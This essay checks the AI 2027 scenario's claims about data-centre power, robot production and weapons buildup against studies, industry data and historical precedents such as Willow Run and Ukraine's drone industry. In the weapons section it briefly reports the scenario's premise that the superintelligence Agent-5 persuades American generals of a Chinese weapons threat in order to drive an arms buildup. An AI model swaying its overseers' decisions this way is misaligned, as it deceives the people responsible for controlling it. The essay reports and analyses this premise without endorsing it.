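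The IEA expects consumption by all data centres to rise from 485 terawatt-hours in 2025 to 950 in 2030, which is an average increase in demand of 53 GW. Dean has AI power capacity growing by 47 GW between the end of 2025 and the end of 2027. At the usual 60–80% of capacity, that would draw another 28 to 38 GW on average, so in two years AI alone would add half to nearly three quarters of the demand the IEA expects all data centres to add in five. The IEA considers such fast near-term growth less likely than it did a year earlier, because bottlenecks have tightened, but it sees a chance of higher demand after 2030, once manufacturers have expanded.

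### Ways round the queue

Many builders have stopped waiting for a grid connection and put power plants on their own land. The industry calls this behind-the-meter power because the generators are on the customer's side of the utility meter. Some sites use it only until the utility connects them, while others, including Meta's Ohio campus, are planned to stay off the grid permanently.

Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?*, count binding orders for 75 GW of equipment to generate power on site at data centers, about 20 GW of it ordered in the second quarter of 2026. They expect on-site plants to power only about 3 GW of computers in the United States by the end of the year. Even after adding the capacity needed for cooling and spare generators, that is under a tenth of the capacity ordered.

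Buyers are getting around the turbine shortage by ordering a wide range of machines. Only three companies make the largest, most efficient turbines, but many more make smaller turbines based on aircraft engines, or piston engines like those that drive ships and lorries. OpenAI's Stargate site in Shackelford County, Texas, will use more than 500 gas engines of 4.25 MW each, or over 2.1 GW in total, to power 1.4 GW of computers. Fuel cells are another option. They cause less air pollution because they turn gas into electricity through a chemical reaction instead of burning it. Google plans to use 900 MW of them in Wyoming, alongside more than a gigawatt of large turbines.

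The IEA is more doubtful about on-site power. It calculates that an off-grid plant needs 30–70% more generating capacity than the data centre uses, partly because AI computers can change their power draw by more than half within a second. Because turbines are scarce, it isn't sure that on-site power is faster at scale. Only about a fifth of the American projects it tracked had started clearing land or building. It expects on-site gas to supply 15–27 GW of data centres by 2030.

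After the same allowance for extra generators, the 75 GW of orders could run 44 to 58 GW of data centres, about twice the IEA's upper figure. Companies placed many of those orders around or after the time the IEA published, which explains some of the gap. Some of the projects behind the orders will also fail, and a second-hand market in turbines is already forming as a result. Developers of off-grid sites often get stuck because lenders want a signed customer, customers want a credible timetable, and a credible timetable requires deposits that the developer can't pay without a loan. But AI companies have become more willing to accept outages. Meta targets 99% uptime at many of its own AI data centres, which allows more than three and a half days of downtime a year, and runs them without backup generators. A company that accepts this needs less spare equipment than the IEA assumes.

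Solar panels with batteries avoid both the turbine queue and the air permit, but most batteries run down after a few hours. Each new battery therefore adds less firm capacity than the one before. Once a grid has enough four-hour batteries to cover every four-hour shortage, the remaining risk is in longer shortages, which another four-hour battery does little to prevent.

The cheapest new supply might come from using the existing grid better. Utilities build for the hottest few days of summer, so much of the system is idle the rest of the time. *Bridging the Gap*, a Goldman Sachs paper (Long and Lee, 2025), estimates that the US grid has 76–126 GW of slack for customers who can pause for a few hours at the peaks. According to *What you need to know about AI energy use*, an Epoch AI guide (Ostrovsky, 2026), using 76 GW of that slack would require a data centre to give up 0.25% of its yearly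 electricity, equivalent to switching off completely for 22 hours a year or running at half power for 44.

Losing 22 hours of computing is well worth it to get connected years earlier, yet surprisingly few data centres have done this. One reason is that markets had no arrangement for paying large customers to cut their use when power is scarce, as CSIS's *Power Access for AI* points out, and planners assumed that AI sites never would. Texas now has something close to such an arrangement. In May 2026 its regulators approved a 760 MW data centre beside an existing gas plant in Freestone County. When the grid operator asks, the data centre has to cut its use or switch to backup, and the plant has to return its full output to the public within 30 minutes. Slack, like generating capacity, is also a national total. A flexible data centre still needs a substation and transformers, so flexibility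 can remove the wait for new power plants but not for this equipment.

### How xAI powered Colossus 2

Colossus 2 is the clearest example of a company paying to bypass the grid. Its gas turbines stand across the state border from its computers, on a former power-company site that an xAI affiliate bought in July 2025. Because of that location, the Tennessee county that handled the air permit for xAI's first Memphis data centre does not decide the permit for these turbines.

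Mississippi allowed the turbines to run for up to 12 months without an air permit as "temporary" equipment. In March 2026 the state's permit board approved 41 permanent turbines totaling 1.2 GW. The site reached a gigawatt about 15 months after xAI bought the building. A developer who ordered a gas plant for the grid in the spring of 2025 would be unlikely to have it running by the end of 2029.

The shortcut depended on a state rule that opponents are challenging in federal court, so other companies may not be able to copy it. The method also exposes neighbours to air pollution. Researchers at the University of Tennessee found that nitrogen dioxide, which aggravates lung disease, spiked near xAI's first Memphis site after the company installed turbines there.

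Stargate's Abilene site took a more ordinary route, starting on its own gas generators, and was due to draw on the grid as it grew. Its first 147 MW took 13 months. *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment paper by Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), estimates that the typical American project takes about 24 months from approval to running chips, compared with 22 in the United Arab Emirates and 42 in Germany.

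### Whether power or chips run out first

CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* calls electricity "the most acutely binding constraint" on American computing. The best-known evidence for this view is a 2025 remark by Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, that the company might have chips in stock "that I can't plug in" (quoted in Tunguz, *What if we run out of capacity*). Nadella was describing a shortage of "warm shells", buildings ready for chips, so his remark concerned construction as well as electricity.

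Patel and Epoch AI disagree on financial grounds. Holbrook and colleagues estimate that a power plant for a gigawatt of computers costs about $5 billion, compared with the roughly $38 billion that Epoch AI estimates for the whole gigawatt. They put the revenue from selling AI models' output at up to $100 billion per gigawatt a year, which would pay for the plant in about 20 days. Phillips-Robins and colleagues assume that the owner rents out the chips instead, which brings in about a quarter as much but would still pay for the plant within three months.

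In the Carnegie model, a year's delay costs a 100 MW American data centre about $550 million over its life, while a doubling of electricity prices costs it about $441 million. It would therefore be worth paying twice as much for power that arrives a year earlier. Patel similarly argues that doubling the price of electricity would raise the cost of owning and running an H100 chip from $1.40 an hour to about $1.50. He thinks buyers will accept inefficient engines and expensive fuel cells because the supply chains for generators are far simpler than those for chips. Ostrovsky thinks American electricity supply will probably keep up.

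Companies' willingness to pay doesn't show how quickly factories can respond, so the argument also needs evidence about what is scarce. If electricity were scarcer than chips in 2026, companies would be replacing old chips as fast as possible. By Dean's figures, the Nvidia generation in wide use in 2025–26 does about 1.5 times as many calculations per watt as the H100, so replacing H100s would give an owner about 50% more computing from the same power connection. Instead, Patel observed that AI companies have been renewing contracts for two-year-old chips at high prices. This is consistent with a shortage of new chips, but it isn't conclusive, because newer racks need heavier cooling and many old buildings can't take them.

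Chips are probably a tighter limit than power on the industry as a whole in 2026 and 2027, though power will delay plenty of individual sites. TSMC's fabs are sold out, and even the IEA, which has reason to emphasise energy, reports a shortage of high-bandwidth memory that it expects to last until at least the end of 2027.

The evidence for a power limit gets stronger after 2027. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expect yearly additions of American data centre capacity to rise from 21 GW in 2026 to 84 GW in 2030, when the grid will be gaining little more than 20 GW of firm capacity a year for all users. On-site plants would have to supply about 60 GW that year, nearly as much as all the binding orders companies have placed so far. Patel is confident that each type of generator can supply tens of gigawatts and that together they will supply hundreds. He may be right, but about 3 GW of running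 computers is little evidence for that.

Labour may be the harder part. About 5,000 people worked on the 1.2 GW Abilene site at its peak. Dwarkesh Patel, who was interviewing Dylan Patel, scaled that up to roughly 400,000 workers for 100 GW, which is half the number of electricians in the US. Dylan Patel agreed that labour is a "humongous constraint". He expects electricians' pay to double or triple again, and builders to import larger ready-made sections of data centres from Asian factories.

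The 50 GW that *AI 2027* projects for the US by December 2027 is therefore possible if AI companies take most of the new firm capacity, on-site plants more than double in a year, and the higher estimates of today's capacity are right. The scenario is less plausible in 2028, when superintelligence sets off a rush to build factories. Every factory would also need a power connection, and developers have already ordered most of the grid plants that could supply them before 2030.

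## How fast robot production could grow

In *AI 2027*, special economic zones are making a million robots a month by the end of 2028. Epoch AI's robot study, from April 2026, is the most thorough check on a number like that. The researchers assume that robots become able to do most manual jobs, so demand is practically unlimited and money is no longer an obstacle. They then estimate how fast output could rise in two ways, first from past surges in the production of complicated goods and then from the factories and parts that robots need.

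### What the world makes now

| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Doubling time, 2022–2025 trend |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | About 16,000 | 6 months |
| Quadrupeds (four-legged robots) | About 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | About 570,000 | 98 months |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | About 33 million | 42 months |
| Drones | About 16 million | 33 months |

Kokotajlo and colleagues count only robots that can help build the next factory, which excludes vacuum cleaners and nearly all drones. The closest existing types are humanoids, quadrupeds and arms, though the scenario's robots would also include new designs. On a looser definition that includes every row of the table, the world already makes about four million robots a month, so the scenario's claim is true today.

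The six-month doubling time for humanoids is an unreliable guide to future growth. Production is easy to double when a company is going from a few hundred robots to a few thousand, and most buyers so far have wanted humanoids for research or publicity because they can't do much useful work. Epoch AI puts more weight on quadrupeds, which customers buy for inspection and security and now cost as little as $1,600.

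Even the number of humanoids now being shipped is uncertain. For the first half of 2026, the research firm Smart Analytics Global counted about 19,100 worldwide, according to *Trung Quốc chiếm hơn 97% lượng robot hình người xuất xưởng* (An ninh Thủ đô, 2026). *Humanoid robot shipments top 22,000 in 1H26 as industrial use gains ground* (Yu, 2026) gave a figure of more than 22,000. A Chinese industry body reported over 40,000 from China alone, according to *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (廖, 2026). The figures may differ partly because they count different things. Unitree, one of the biggest makers, built 5,716 humanoids in 2025, shipped 5,511 and booked sales of 5,215.

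The growth rate is more certain. Smart Analytics Global counted 5,100 humanoids in the first half of 2025, so its figure rose 3.7-fold in a year, doubling about every six months. Growth has been less steady for single companies. AGIBOT (2026), the Shanghai firm that led the market, announced in March that it had made 5,000 humanoids in three months. Smart Analytics Global counted 8,400 shipments from the firm in the first half of the year, which suggests that its output didn't rise much in the spring.

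Arms are by far the most useful robots in factories today, and the International Federation of Robotics expects only moderate growth in them. Its *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026) counts more than 600,000 installed in 2025, up 11%. The federation forecasts 655,000 for 2026 and 806,000 for 2029, according to CursDeGuvernare's *Peste 5 mil. de roboți industriali activi în fabrici, la nivel global* (2026). At that pace, annual installations would double in about ten years.

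### What sudden demand has done to production

The table lists Epoch AI's cases of demand shocks, meaning sudden, very large rises in demand. A multiplier of 2.8 means factories made 2.8 times as much each year as the year before. The last column is the second multiplier divided by the first.

| Case | Yearly multiplier before | Yearly multiplier after | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
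| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | About 1.0 | 4.65 | 4.7 |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | About 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 |

Epoch AI's range for the most comparable cases is 1.4 to 2.2, which matches the figures for planes, tanks and shells. Rubber is the high outlier. The US started with almost no synthetic rubber industry and needed four years to build one, even with wartime funding.

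The drone row probably understates what happened in Ukraine. It is labelled as world production of FPV drones, small craft that a pilot steers through an onboard camera. Their production grew from artisan workshops to over two million a year, and a multiplier of 1.32 is too low to explain that growth in the time it took. The row makes more sense as a figure for all drones, where other production dilutes the growth in Ukraine. The case matters because drone makers started without purpose-built factories, which humanoid makers probably can't do.

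Quadruped output now doubles every 10 months, or grows about 2.3-fold a year. Multiplying that growth by the range of 1.4 to 2.2 gives 3.2-fold to 5.1-fold a year, so output would double every five to seven months. Epoch AI rounds this to five to eight months, and gives 10 to 16 months for arms, drones and wheeled robots.

The researchers assume that growth in humanoid production slows to a doubling every nine months by the end of 2027, when factories would be making about 200,000 humanoids and 500,000 quadrupeds a year. If demand then jumped, three years of accelerated growth would bring production to 10–30 million humanoids and 15–60 million quadrupeds a year by the end of 2030.

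The top of the humanoid range looks too high. It needs output to grow 5.5-fold a year for three years, and nothing in the table grew that fast, not even American tank production, which drew on the car industry. The estimate multiplies an already steep trend by a wartime acceleration, which double-counts some of the enthusiasm behind that trend. If humanoid output grew 1.9-fold to 4.65-fold a year, as in the Second World War cases, it would be between 1.4 million and 20 million at the end of 2030.

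### Building a robot factory, or converting one

Tesla began trial production of cars in Shanghai eight months after breaking ground. Car assembly is mechanically closer to humanoid assembly than most manufacturing is, so Epoch AI takes 6 to 9 months as the best case for building a new robot factory in China, where 10 to 12 months is more usual. Elsewhere, a new factory typically takes two years or more. In the West, converting a car plant is faster, at 6 to 10 months. Ford, for example, switched its three-million-square-foot Louisville plant from petrol to electric vehicles in 8 to 10 months.

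Tesla is now trying this with humanoids at Fremont, California. It stopped making the Model S and Model X there in May 2026 and removed the old line in 46 days, according to *Tesla ends a 14-year Model S and Model X era at Fremont* (ClubAlfa, 2026). By 21 October it had begun "early production" of its Optimus robot and installed most of a line that Musk says can make a million robots a year, according to *Tesla begins humanoid production in California* (Owens, 2026). Musk thought reaching that rate would take "a year, maybe longer".

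So the conversion took about five months, slightly better than the best case, but full output will come at least 17 months after the last car. Chip fabs have the same gap between first production and full output. Musk had warned that Optimus production would be extremely slow at first because everything about it is new, and *Tesla zlikwidowała linię Modelu S i X* (2026) reports that the robot has about 10,000 different parts. Tesla also had a pilot line at Fremont before it started, which a carmaker new to robots wouldn't have.

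How many factories a given output needs is much less clear. Epoch AI works from RoboFab, a 70,000-square-foot plant where the American company Agility Robotics makes humanoids:

1. Agility's target is 10,000 humanoids a year. The researchers assume it will manage 60% of that, or 6,000.
2. That is about 0.09 humanoids a year for each square foot, close to the 0.1 cars that car factories manage.
3. Ten million humanoids a year would therefore need around 110 million square feet, or 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas.
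4. At 2,000 construction workers per plant, building them would take 40,000 people. Running them would take another 40,000 to 120,000.

RoboFab currently makes only 150 to 500 humanoids a year, so the calculation rests on a target at least twelve times the plant's current output. The staffing figure also looks low. Agility intends to employ 500 people at the plant, and the same ratio across 110 million square feet would mean nearly 800,000 workers. Larger plants would need fewer people per robot, but the reduction would have to be very large to reach the assumed figure. Still, a wartime economy could find 800,000 workers, and in *AI 2027* displaced office workers are eager for the jobs.

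Other estimates of what car factories could produce are far higher. In *How quickly could robots scale up?*, Todd estimates that converted car factories could make a billion robots a year in under five years. He also argues that costs would drop quickly. He assumes that a humanoid costs $100,000 at first and that the cost falls 20% with each doubling of output, so ten doublings would bring it to about $11,000.

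The gap between a billion and Epoch AI's tens of millions comes largely from how car production is converted into robot production. Todd converts by weight, which gives twenty 100-kilogram robots per two-ton car. Converting by floor area gives about one robot per car. Readers of *How quickly could robots scale up?* objected on the forum LessWrong that a humanoid has far more motors and joints per kilogram than a car, and so needs more machine time. Todd accepted a factor of two for this, which still leaves ten robots per car.

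Tesla's plan for Fremont fits the higher estimates better. At the density Epoch AI assumes, making a million humanoids a year would take about 11 million square feet, more than twice the size of Tesla's Shanghai factory. Tesla intends to make that many in the space freed by dropping two slow-selling cars, while it keeps building other models next door. Either robot lines can be much denser than Epoch AI assumes, or Musk's target of a million a year is a long way off. Fremont's output in late 2027 will be some of the best evidence of which is true.

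### The shortage of precision gears

Factories also need parts, and robots account for a tiny share of demand for most of them. The world makes seven billion cameras a year, and a million humanoids would use less than 0.1% of them. Bearings, batteries and wiring are similarly plentiful.

High-precision reducers, the gearboxes between a motor and a joint, are in the tightest supply. Motors spin fast with little force, and a reducer trades speed for force so that a small motor can lift a heavy limb. A humanoid needs 20 to 40 of them. Manufacturers make about three million planetary reducers a year, for load-bearing joints such as thighs, and about two million cycloidal reducers, which are common in elbows. If each robot uses six planetary and four cycloidal reducers, each supply is enough for 500,000 humanoids a year, about thirty times the 2025 output.

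The table sets Epoch AI's limits against the 12 million a year in *AI 2027*, treating every robot as a humanoid.

| Part | Humanoids a year that present supply allows | Growth in supply needed for 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| Planetary and cycloidal reducers | 500,000 | 24-fold |
| Strain wave reducers, for wrists and fingers | 1 million | 12-fold |
| Torque sensors and high-resolution encoders | 1.25 million | About 10-fold |
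| Planetary roller screws | 1.5 million | 8-fold |
| Lead screws and ball screws | 2.5 million | About 5-fold |
| Motion controllers | 3.75 million | About 3-fold |
| Servo motors | 4.5 million | Nearly 3-fold |

These limits assume that robot makers get the whole world's supply of parts, so the real limits are lower. For parts other than reducers, though, Epoch AI thinks public data probably miss some production, which would raise the limits. Tesla's current Optimus has roughly 50 actuators, the units that move a joint, in each hand. If other makers built similar hands, the number of reducers per robot could triple, which would lower the limits further. But warehouse work doesn't need such hands, and better software has often made up for simple grippers.

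Reducers are much easier to make than chips because their tolerances are in micrometres instead of nanometres and they don't need clean rooms. Chinese suppliers are already expanding aggressively. Epoch AI expects supply to double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030 even without a shock. With a shock, it thinks 10-fold to 30-fold growth is plausible by the end of 2030, enough for 5–15 million humanoids a year. The scenario's 24-fold growth is within that range, but Epoch AI's estimate is for growth over three years.

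The US may also have to do without the Chinese part of that supply. An ninh Thủ đô reported that in late July 2026 the US banned imports of some Chinese humanoids and quadrupeds and of related parts. In *AI 2027* the two countries are in an arms race, so the American zones would presumably have to rely on Japanese reducers and whatever American firms could make.

### One year in the scenario, three years in the study

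Epoch AI considers a demand shock at the end of 2027, when superintelligence arrives in *AI 2027*. It judges that production of 1.5–3 million humanoids a year is clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and that 5–10 million is plausible if several waves of factories finish on time and reducer supply grows quickly. It thinks more than 15 million would require unusually good luck. These figures are lower than those from past surges because much of 2028 would be spent building capacity.

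In the scenario, annual robot production reaches 12 million after one year. If all of these robots were humanoids, output would have to rise 60-fold in 2028, from 200,000. That rise would take four years at the wartime growth rate of American fighter production, and a little under three at that of American tank production.

Counting other kinds of robot closes much of this gap. The next table applies the growth rates above to one year instead of three and adds robot arms, whose output would be about 680,000 a year by the end of 2027.

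| Yearly rate of output | End of 2027 | End of 2028, on trend | End of 2028, with wartime acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 200,000 | 500,000 | 0.7–1.1 million |
| Quadrupeds | 500,000 | 1,150,000 | 1.6–2.5 million |
| Arms | 680,000 | 740,000 | 1.0–1.6 million |
| Total | 1.4 million | 2.4 million | 3.3–5.2 million |

The scenario's output is two to four times too high when measured against the last column, compared with 11 to 17 times too high for humanoids alone. But the last column is optimistic, since output can't rise far above trend until new factories open. If output follows the trend, the scenario is five times too high. That comparison also favors the scenario, because it compares the whole world's output with that of only the American and Chinese zones.

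Judging by Epoch AI's estimates, ordinary managers seem likely to reach a million robots a month, counting humanoids and quadrupeds together, by about the end of 2030. Epoch's middle estimates for that date are 5–10 million humanoids and 8–15 million quadrupeds a year. The total of 13–25 million is more than the 12 million needed, but the two types compete for the same reducers, so factories probably couldn't reach the middle of both ranges at once. A million humanoids a month would come in 2031 or later.

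### What superintelligent planners could speed up

Epoch AI's three-year figure is for human managers. Kokotajlo and Lifland, two of the scenario's five authors, assume that superintelligent managers would convert the economy about five times faster than it was converted in the Second World War. They call this a reasonable guess but are very uncertain about it. Dividing Epoch AI's three years by five gives about seven months.

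The scenario allows roughly that much time. It has already reached mid-2028 when it describes the zones, perhaps six months before production reaches a million robots a month. The scenario and the study are therefore consistent if one accepts the factor of five, and the claim depends almost entirely on that factor.

Some people think the factor should be larger. One commenter on *How quickly could robots scale up?* guessed that superintelligence could reach a billion humanoids a year within about a year, about 80 times the scenario's rate. The commenter reasoned that wartime aircraft output grew tenfold in a year or two, and assumed humanoid output would grow tenfold a year even under human management. Todd replied that wartime factories hadn't quite sustained that pace for five years, though he agreed that superintelligence might speed things up another fivefold. The multipliers in Epoch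 AI's table are all below five.

The strongest argument for a large speed-up is better design. A superintelligence would have years of thinking time before the first factory was converted, and could choose robots that avoid the scarce parts. A robot on wheels has no hips, knees or ankles, so it needs fewer of the planetary reducers that limit humanoid production, and simple grippers don't need the small reducers used in fingers. Planners could also order parts early, prepare the new line while the old one was still running, and guide inexperienced workers through each step. Chinese builders can already finish a factory in six to nine months, so planners there would have less wasted time to remove.

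A fivefold speedup is hard to believe for the physical work, though. It would shorten a 6-to-10-month conversion to between five and nine weeks, and Tesla needed more than six weeks at Fremont just to remove the old equipment. The year Musk expects to spend raising output is even harder to shorten, because engineers find many of a new line's faults only by running it. Reducer makers, their machine-tool suppliers, and the makers of sensors and screws would also all have to expand in about the same half-year.

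Epoch AI also leaves out robots that build robots, which could matter a great deal in later years but would do little in the first year. Early factories are short of gears and finished production lines but can hire plenty of people, so extra labor wouldn't help much. Robots could keep a plant running through the night, though human shifts can do that too.

The shock might also arrive late. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee debate whether better software would be enough to make humanoid robots useful. Cotra, of the AI evaluator METR, thinks poor control software is the main reason they aren't useful yet. If so, better AI would make existing robots worth buying almost at once, and the shock would arrive in December 2027, as the scenario assumes. Lee, a journalist who covers AI, thinks the bodies are also inadequate, citing hands without enough touch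 sensors, short battery life and joints that wear out. He expects 10 to 20 years between a prototype that matches people and 100 million or more affordable robots.

Lee's main example is Starship, whose delivery robots already worked well on pavements six years ago and still aren't everywhere. He attributes this partly to thin profits, but a robot that could replace a factory worker would be much more profitable. His point about wear is a stronger objection to the scenario. If a robot's elbow fails after a week, the replacement motor or gears come out of the same limited supply as parts for new robots. A million robots a month would add far less to the workforce if they broke down often.

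Superintelligent managers could plausibly work twice as fast as human ones, given how much they could do in design and preparation. That would cut the time needed from about three years to a year and a half. Starting when the zones open in mid-2028, production would reach a million robots a month, of mixed types, around the end of 2029. To meet the scenario's date, nearly everything would have to go five times faster at the first attempt. If the robots all had to be humanoids with good hands, even the end of 2029 would probably be too early.

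## Weapons production and military deployment

In *AI 2027*, the special economic zones that build robots in 2028 also build weapons. The buildup begins in mid-2028, when the superintelligence Agent-5 persuades American generals that China is developing "terrifying new weapons" and promises them an arsenal to match. Both countries are heavily armed at some point in 2029, so the buildup takes roughly 6 to 18 months.

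A new weapon reaches an army in four steps. Engineers design it, crews test it (ideally against someone trying to make it fail), factories make it in quantity, and the army fields it. Fielding a weapon means giving it to units that have trained with it, know the army's doctrine for when to use it, and can get spare parts and ammunition. Forecasters can easily treat these steps as one, because people use "weapon" for a drawing, a prototype or a million finished copies.

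Three of the five ideas Kokotajlo and colleagues list for Agent-5's arsenal are software for analysing intelligence, commanding forces, and spying, which includes hacking. The military could run these programs on computers it already has, so they could plausibly be in use within months. The timeline for the physical weapons is much harder to explain.

### A bomber an hour

The scenario's buildup is modeled on the Second World War. In Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Alexander's main example is Willow Run, the Michigan factory where Ford built B-24 bombers.

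| Date | What happened at Willow Run | Months since the request |
|---|---|---|
| December 1940 | The government asks Ford to build 1,200 B-24s | 0 |
| April 1941 | Ford breaks ground | 4 |
| December 1941 | Workers finish the first B-24 part and the airfield's concrete | 12 |
| May 1942 | The first bomber flies | 17 |
| April 1944 | The plant makes 453 bombers in a month, its peak rate | 40 |
| June 1945 | The last bomber leaves the plant | 54 |

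Alexander says Ford was making a bomber an hour three years after the request, but the plant took three years and four months to reach that rate. Building and equipping the factory took only 13 months of that time, and getting from the first bomber to full speed took another 23 months. The date of the request comes from Weber (2001), in *A Historical Perspective*, and the date of the first flight comes from Business Insider.

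Much of the trouble came from applying car-making methods to a far more complicated product. Car factories stamp identical parts with metal dies, and a B-24 had 1,225,000 parts. Ford needed more than 30,000 dies, as many as eight or nine new car models would need, according to the Ann Arbor District Library. Nine hundred people worked around the clock, seven days a week, to design the tooling.

The government also kept changing the bomber's design, and each change required slow, expensive alterations to the production line. Critics called the plant "Will it Run", according to *Willow Run Bomber Plant*, a history of the site by The Henry Ford museum. Senator Harry Truman, who was investigating waste in war production, visited in April 1942 and February 1943, and Ford's explanations didn't impress him. The air force eventually decided to mass-produce a few basic models and send the finished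 aircraft to separate centres, where crews modified them for each theatre of war.

The country as a whole did better than any single plant. American factories made 921 warplanes in 1939 and 96,318 in 1944, according to Air & Space Magazine's *300,000 Airplanes*, a 105-fold increase in five years, or about 2.5-fold a year. Even the 1944 total was below the 125,000 aircraft President Roosevelt had asked to be built in 1943.

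Willow Run is a weaker precedent for the scenario's weapons than for its robots, because Consolidated Aircraft had already designed the B-24 that Ford built there. The 40 months therefore cover mass production but leave out most of the design and testing. In the scenario's favour, Ford had to build the largest assembly plant in the world on open land, while Agent-5 can begin with existing car factories.

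Alexander attributes Ford's speed to almost unlimited money, almost unlimited government support, talented managers, and an existing company that could build and staff factories. He expects superintelligences to have all four. The scenario assumes that if 1940s bureaucrats could convert an economy in three years, superintelligences could do it in one. Alexander is sceptical of this step, but he says his objections are only vague rules of thumb and that his co-authors have researched the question carefully.

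Willow Run also reached its peak just as demand fell. In September 1944 Ford was planning to make 650 bombers a month, but the government sharply cut its order because the war was moving towards Japan and the air force wanted the newer B-29. This problem would be worse in a race between superintelligences. If designs improved every few months, a factory that took a year to reach full speed would be making obsolete weapons by then, unless its owners could change the product without rebuilding the line.

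### Ukraine's drones

Ukraine's drone makers constantly change their designs. After Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, volunteers and small workshops began assembling FPV drones, which pilots steer by camera, from hobbyist parts. Makers exceeded President Zelensky's target of a million drones for 2024. Ukraine's defence ministry said it bought more than 1.5 million drones that year and planned to buy about 4.5 million FPV drones in 2025.

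An FPV workshop needs benches, soldering irons and perhaps some 3D printers, but not thousands of dies. The industry could therefore grow by adding workshops, and makers could alter a design without scrapping expensive tools. They needed that freedom because the Russians were adapting too. When Russian jammers blocked the radio link between pilot and drone, Ukrainian makers switched to other frequencies. Later, both sides flew drones that unspool a thin fibre-optic cable, which jammers can't block.

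In effect, the Ukrainians ran all four steps at once. Soldiers tested new designs in combat and told the makers what had failed, so the makers could change the next batch. A failed test cost a few hundred dollars. This is the best evidence that the steps can overlap, and it supports the scenario, at least for small and cheap weapons. But Ukraine still took about two years to go from workshop production to a million drones a year, even under the extreme pressure of an invasion.

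Those workshops also depended on Chinese factories. Ukraine and Russia now each build drones in huge numbers from cheap, mass-produced Chinese components, according to *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners* (Roblin, 2026). The motors, batteries and cameras came from an industry that had grown for years to serve hobbyists and photographers. Ukraine's record therefore shows how fast assembly can grow when the parts are already plentiful.

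*AI 2027* describes an arms race in which the US and China become heavily armed at about the same time. For small drones, China would probably get there well before the US, because the Chinese zones could draw on the country's existing drone industry from the first day, which the American zones presumably couldn't do.

### Replicator and Drone Dominance

The US has tried twice to build cheap autonomous weapons quickly. The Pentagon announced Replicator in August 2023 and promised to field thousands of systems within 18 to 24 months, or by August 2025 at the latest. The Pentagon had reportedly fielded only hundreds by then. Members of the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) explained at a March hearing that responsibility for larger attack drones had since gone to a unit called the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group.

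Drone Dominance, a program that began in late 2025, covers small drones. The War Department, as the Trump administration calls the Defense Department, describes it as a two-year effort costing $1.1 billion. In a series of competitions called Gauntlets, soldiers fly the companies' drones, and the best performers get orders. The plan was to start with 30,000 drones from 12 companies at $5,000 each and end with 150,000 from five companies at $2,300 each, according to the U.S. Army's *War Department asks industry to make more than 300K drones, quickly, cheaply*.

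| | Plan | Result |
|---|---|---|
| First-round orders | 30,000 drones | 22,320 |
| First-round deliveries | All within 4½ months | 13,440, or 60%, after more than five months |
| Companies that had delivered in full | All | 3 of 11 |
| All rounds | More than 300,000 by 2027 | A little over 80,000 ordered or planned by September 2026 |

The first orders were smaller than promised. In March 2026 an official said the winners would get orders for 30,000 drones and deliver them within five months (DefenseScoop, 2026). The Pentagon then ordered 20,000, according to Breaking Defense, partly because the third-placed company had no contract yet. The order had grown to 22,320 by 25 August, the date of Roblin's delivery count.

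Roblin thinks the delays are likely due to a shortage of parts, especially sensors, motors, batteries, chips and navigation systems. American law bars the military from using Chinese components, and American and European suppliers don't make enough of their own. Before the first orders went out, West, a Pentagon official, told the Senate that they might strain the suppliers of American-made components. The orders were partly meant to create demand that would persuade those suppliers to expand.

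Neros, which had specialised early in mass-producing FPV drones, was the first company to deliver in full and got a bonus order for another 2,000. The Pentagon listed every drone delivered by three of the companies as awaiting inspection, possibly because of faulty components or its own paperwork.

Testing in the second round of the Drone Dominance Program took about three months, from the qualifying event to the choice of winners. Forty-nine companies entered the qualifier in June, and the best went on to Fort Carson, Colorado, in August. There they had to hit targets up to 15 kilometres away, fly partly at night and cope with jamming, according to ExecutiveGov's *Drone Dominance Program Selects Top 5 for 60,000-Drone Order*. Each company had about five weeks to supply 120 armed drones. In September the Pentagon said it would buy about 60,000 drones from the winners, as Harper (2026) reported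 in *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program*.

Defense Daily's *Perennial Autonomy, Neros Take Top Spots In Drone Dominance Gauntlet II Competitions* values the round at $300 million, or $5,000 a drone, so the price hasn't started to fall. The plan needs about 220,000 more drones from the later rounds, the last of which should begin around August 2027. If that round's orders take as long as the first round's, soldiers will get the final drones in 2028.

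These numbers are small by Ukrainian standards. Ukraine's drone makers would need about four days to fill the Pentagon's whole first-round order at a rate of two million drones a year, which is well below what Ukraine planned for 2025.

Getting drones into use has turned out to be a separate problem from producing them. In September the Army had fielded 10,000 small attack drones and was fielding another 30,000, which it considered enough for every squad, according to MeriTalk's *Army Moves to Equip Every Squad With Small Drones*. That is more than Drone Dominance had delivered, so the Army must have been counting other purchases. But the Army still had to qualify pilots at the squad level. Its drone director, Colonel Gregory Merkl, also wanted soldiers to practise against jamming at their home bases, which requires working out with aviation regulators how to use the radio spectrum safely.

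Delivery announcements can also be misleading when they combine different kinds of systems. In November 2026 the Pentagon announced that it had sent more than 25,000 drone and counter-drone systems to its Middle East command that year. Only about 1,300 were attack drones, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Delivers Over 25,000 Drones, Counter-Drone Systems to CENTCOM*. Over 24,000 were defences against enemy drones, and a little over 100 were unmanned boats and submarines.

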